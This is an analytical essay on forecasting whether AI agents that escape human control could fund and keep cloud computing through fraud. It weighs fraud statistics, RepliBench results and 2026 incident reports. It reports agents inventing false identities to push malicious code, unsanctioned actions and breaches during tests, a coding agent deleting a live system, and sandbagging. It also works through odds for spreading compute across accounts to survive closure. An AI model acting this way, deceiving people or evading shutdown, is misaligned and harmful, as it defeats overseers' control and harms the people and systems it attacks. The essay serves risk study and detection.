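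One confirmed success disproves a claim that something is impossible. But a list of successes can't show how often people succeed, because it leaves out the failures. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts at some crime. A success rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 10 successes, and a rate of 10 percent would produce about 1,000. An analyst who needs five examples could probably find them in either case, so finding five is almost no evidence of which rate is right.

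The same gap exists for AI-assisted crime. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that criminals' use of AI-generated content for scams and fraud is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or serious these crimes are.

### Is it easier to stop the crime or the spending?

Participants on an online AI safety forum disagreed about how hard it would be to shut down agents that had escaped human control. One argued that it is hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. The same participant thought that agents would become easier to detect and shut down as more of them began operating.

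Others doubted that governments could close off the supply, because so many firms in so many countries sell or rent suitable machines. One argued that agents working in dozens or hundreds of separate groups might be as hard to eliminate as insurgencies and hacker networks have been, but accepted that the world could probably keep such agents away from most of the supply. Another had rented several powerful machines the week before without an identity check.

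Fraud data support the view that the crime is hard to stop. In England and Wales, there was roughly one charge or summons for every 760 frauds in the household survey. The data are less clear about whether the spending is easy to stop, partly because that could mean two things. A provider can refuse an agent at sign-up, which lowers the entry chance, or close the account later, which raises the closure rate. The rental without an identity check shows only that entry is sometimes easy, because the customer was presumably honest and gave the provider no reason to close the account.

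Easy entry at a few providers can matter a great deal even when the average acceptance rate is low. Suppose 19 providers reject every false application and a twentieth accepts 60 percent of them. The average acceptance rate is 3 percent, but an applicant who tries all 20 has a 60 percent chance of getting an account. Any accounts the applicant got would all be with one provider, which could close them together.

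The comparison with insurgencies also has a selection problem. People remember the groups that survived for years and rarely cite those that the police broke up in their first month. A forecaster using insurgencies as a reference class would need to count the short-lived ones too.

The size of the AI model also affects the forecast. In one rough estimate from the discussion, a very large model would run across 20 machines with eight data-centre chips each, and even that would be only borderline workable. A customer who rents 160 chips is much more conspicuous than one who uses a free trial. Spreading the machines over 20 accounts would make each customer look smaller, but if each account independently had a 90 percent chance of surviving the month, the chance that all 20 survived would be about 12 percent, so the agent would need spare accounts or a smaller model.

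### The direction of each distortion

A forecaster who takes a success rate or an account lifetime from fraud records and applies it to an agent could be wrong for any of these reasons:

| Distortion | Effect on the forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected successes | Too low | Frauds that nobody notices are missing from the successes |
| Unrecorded failures | Too high | Refusals that nobody logs are missing from the attempts |
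| Too many careless offenders | Too low | Careful fraudsters keep accounts longer, but investigators catch fewer of them |
| Payouts instead of tenancies | Too high | A theft counts as a success even if the account closes the next day |
| Lifetimes cut short by choice | Too low | A fraudster who empties an account might have been able to keep it |
| Human assets an agent may lack | Too high | A person has a body and a legal identity, and may have accomplices |
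| Advantages an agent may have | Too low | Software can work quickly, wait indefinitely and run as many copies |

Four of these distortions make the forecast too low and three make it too high, but the net error depends on their sizes. Suppose the recorded success rate is 5 percent. Correcting for undetected successes might triple the odds of success, while correcting for an AI agent's lack of a legal identity might divide them by ten. Together, these corrections would lower the rate to about 1.6 percent.

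A provider could measure most of the distortions in its own records with a random audit. But if people committed all the frauds in those records, the provider could not learn from them how an agent differs from a person.

The most obvious difference is that an agent has no identity to prove. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents have neither a body nor legal standing, so a provider has no person to hold liable. Qu and colleagues therefore expect agents to have significant difficulty with traditional banking, although they consider self-sustaining agents an emerging possibility rather than pure speculation.

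*Who is the 'I' in AI?* also describes agents' advantages. Agents can run at machine speed and copy themselves, and no one can reliably tell one agent from thousands of others with the same structure. This complicates counting offenders, because 1,000 copies could count as 1,000 offenders or as one.

Copies of an AI agent may also be less useful than the same number of people. Human fraudsters differ in skill and habits, so a check that stops one may not stop the next, but copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. Once a provider has learned to recognise that mistake, the remaining attempts could have almost no chance of success, and the provider could close existing accounts all at once.

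Identity checks may also work differently on software. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that the systems for deciding who may act and who is accountable were designed for people and predictable machines, and that applying them unchanged to agents leads to systematic failures. Such failures could raise or lower an agent's chance of success. A bank that requires a passport will block an agent that has none, but a provider that assumes every customer is human may have no procedure for detecting an agent.

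Cloud providers may also change their checks once agents become common customers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes an identity system for agents that combines technical and behavioural "fingerprints" with a cryptographic identity and a way of assigning liability. If providers required something like this, the success rates of earlier human fraud would be a poor guide to an agent's chances.

### One attempt and one account

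Suppose an agent makes a single attempt to open a single account. If a is the chance that the attempt succeeds and s is the chance that an open account survives each month, the chance that the agent has the account for a full year is

a × s¹².

For a, we can use the range of 0.65 to 48.6 percent, which came from applying different recording probabilities to the same recorded success rate of 5 percent. For s, we can use an invented range of 50 to 90 percent. The table shows how many accounts would last a year for every million attempts:

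| Entry chance | 50% monthly survival | 70% monthly survival | 90% monthly survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65% | 2 | 90 | 1,800 |
| 5% | 12 | 690 | 14,000 |
| 13.6% | 33 | 1,900 | 38,000 |
| 48.6% | 120 | 6,700 | 137,000 |

The results range from about 2 in a million to 14 percent. Moving from the lowest to the highest entry chance multiplies the result by about 75, while doing the same for the survival rate multiplies it by 1.8¹², or almost 1,160. Survival has the larger effect because the account has to survive 12 times, while the agent has to get in only once.

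Whether the entry chance or survival matters more depends on how long the agent needs the account. Over one month, the survival assumption changes the result by a factor of only 1.8, so the entry chance matters far more. Survival becomes the more important assumption in the eighth month, when its factor reaches 110. For a forecast about a full year, refining the estimate of how often false applications succeed may therefore help less than refining the estimate of survival.

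Forecasters who are unsure about survival rates can also go wrong by averaging the possible rates before calculating the result. Suppose a forecaster thinks an account's monthly survival rate is equally likely to be 50 or 90 percent, and uses 70 percent. The account then has a 1.4 percent chance of lasting a year. But the chance is 0.02 percent at the lower rate and 28 percent at the higher one, so the correct forecast is the average of those two chances, 14 percent, which is ten times as high.

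The two assumptions are consistent only if most of the fraudulent accounts close for a reason that the provider doesn't record as fraud, such as an unpaid bill. The entry chance of 48.6 percent came from assuming that the provider records only one in 20 successful frauds. If it recognised and closed half of its fraudulent accounts every month, it would have nearly all of them on record within a year.

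If the unrecognised accounts stayed open, 95 percent of the accounts would last the year. The agent's chance would then be 0.486 × 0.95, or 46 percent, well above the highest figure in the table. The table is therefore useful for comparing the assumptions, but the agent's chance could fall outside its range.

### What changes when the agent can try again

An agent that can make repeated attempts loses money when one fails, but it can carry on. The replacement condition from the comparison with one-time theft then applies, which means that an account must earn enough before it closes to pay for the next one. With a closure rate h, a cost per attempt c and a monthly surplus v, the lowest entry chance that satisfies the condition is

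a = hc/v.

If each attempt costs $50 and a success yields a surplus of $200 a month, the break-even success rate is 2.5 percent when monthly survival is 90 percent and 12.5 percent when it is 50 percent.

If an agent can replace the accounts it loses, the entry chance matters more than survival. A new account costs $103 on average at an entry chance of 48.6 percent and about 75 times as much, $7,692, at 0.65 percent. An account earns $400 over its life if monthly survival is 50 percent and only five times as much, $2,000, if it is 90 percent. The agent can therefore afford replacements at both survival rates if the entry chance is 48.6 percent, but at neither if it is 0.65 percent.

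The chance of lasting a year also depends less on each account's monthly survival rate. If an agent starts every month with three accounts and closures are independent, its chance of always keeping at least one for a year is 20 percent at a monthly survival rate of 50 percent, and 99 percent at a rate of 90 percent. These results differ by a factor of five, compared with almost 1,160 for a single account. Adding a 5 percent monthly risk that all three accounts close together lowers them to 11 and 53 percent.

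These figures assume that the agent can always replace closed accounts to get back to three. If half its accounts closed every month, it could not afford to do this at the two lower entry chances in the table. A forecaster should check the cost of replacement first and calculate the chance of lasting a year only where the agent can afford it.

### Tests of agents

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing an identity check to get access to cloud computing. They illustrated this with results for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, so those results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

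AISI has published results up to summer 2025 from RepliBench, a set of 20 self-replication tasks that includes its simplified identity checks. AISI reports that on 11 of these tasks, the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in early 2023, while two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time by summer 2025.

An agent's average success rate across steps doesn't give its chance of completing the whole process, because it has to complete every step in sequence. If there were four independent steps with a 60 percent chance of success each, the agent would complete all four 13 percent of the time. If the chances were 95, 95, 40 and 10 percent, the average would still be 60 percent, but the agent would complete all four less than 4 percent of the time. One difficult identity check could therefore stop an agent with a high average score.

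The results also differ by stage. The five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. This looks like the forecast's distinction between entry and survival, and suggests that an agent that is good at getting in may not be good at staying. But the tasks probably measure whether an agent can keep a program running on a machine, not whether a provider would let it keep the account.

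When it published these results, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself in the real world or would try to without being told.

Test scores may be too high because the tasks are simpler than the real ones, or too low if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs that models had planned to sandbag and found none, though it says its methods could have missed some cases. It adds that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

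Agents also probably improve much faster than human fraudsters. A success rate from human fraud in 2022 may still be roughly right in 2026 if the checks have not changed much, but a RepliBench score from early 2023 was out of date by summer 2025. A forecast about agents therefore needs a date, and human fraud data can't show how an agent's chances will change by then.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by giving people and agents the same simulated check. Suppose people passed 80 percent of the time and agents 20 percent. The people's odds of passing would be 4 to 1 and the agents' 1 to 4, so the agents' odds would be one sixteenth as high. If a corrected human success rate is 13.6 percent, dividing the corresponding odds by 16 gives a success rate of about 1 percent for agents. The adjustment would work only if the people in the test were about as skilled as real fraudsters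 and the simulated check was equally realistic for both groups.

### An agent that invented identities

In summer 2026, AISI gave a fictional cybersecurity challenge to agents running on newer models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* reports that AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

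In the most serious case, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that the agent created several false online identities and used them to try to persuade a project maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so the case is evidence that an agent may invent identities if that seems useful for its task. It is much weaker evidence about identity checks at banks or cloud providers, because the agent was trying to influence a reviewer rather than to prove who it was or pay for anything. The test conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally limit what the models do in cybersecurity, according to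 The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents created fake identities during UK cyber tests*.

Unlike most fraud records, this test has a known number of attempts. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8 percent of the 122 runs, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 4 to 14 percent. Some runs had more than one such action, so dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would overstate the rate at 16 percent. Anthropic's agent took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's took two. To compare the two companies' models, a forecaster would also need to know how many runs each model had.

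News coverage of the test shows how errors could get into a database of AI incidents. The summary of ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) attributes the false identities to models from two companies. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic confirmed its agent was responsible, while both of OpenAI's cases involved forbidden use of the internet. A researcher who relied on the ABC summary would wrongly record false identities for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The headline could also lead the researcher to record the deception as successful, although the reviewer refused the code.

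### The dark figure of AI incidents

Records of real AI incidents are incomplete for many of the same reasons as records of fraud. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used a literature review and 14 expert interviews to examine whether outsiders could detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They concluded that outsiders could not do so in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone, because many of the most revealing traces are in companies' private data.

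They rated an AI system copying itself across computer networks as hard to detect from public sources but much easier for a regulator with access to company records. This resembles cloud fraud, where the provider can see far more than outsiders can.

Bollinger and colleagues also state that nobody has confirmed a real case of loss of control. That is some evidence that such cases are rare, but its strength depends on the detection probability. If ten cases had occurred and each independently had a 5 percent chance of being detected, the chance of having no confirmed cases would be about 60 percent. With a 50 percent chance of detecting each case, it would be about one in 1,000.

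Outsiders have had more success finding less serious incidents. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has collected hundreds of them by searching conversations with AI systems that users shared publicly. An incident can appear in this collection only if a user notices something odd and posts it. An agent that runs without a human sponsor may have no such user, so the collection could miss the cases that matter most for forecasts of self-sustaining agents.

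Companies may also record an AI incident as something else, just as a provider may record a fraud as a bad debt. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A company looking only at its list of outages might see no difference between this case and a human engineer's mistake.

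Even recognised incidents can take time to become public. AISI detected the activity in its cybersecurity test on 28 July 2026 and disclosed it on 4 August. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. A forecaster who counted public incidents at the end of June would have missed any of these breaches that had already happened. As with chargebacks, reporting delays make the most recent months look safer than they were.

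The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look. Daily Sabah cites a Reuters report that OpenAI widened an investigation into hacking by its agents after it found evidence of other breakouts. A wider investigation may find more cases, so the count of known breakouts can rise even if agents don't break out more often.

The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face first became public as an ordinary intrusion. OpenAI's technical report and press coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Without OpenAI's finding, the attack might still be recorded as the work of human hackers. Fraud records could contain similar mistakes, because a provider that closes an account over an unpaid bill may never learn whether a person or an AI agent opened it.
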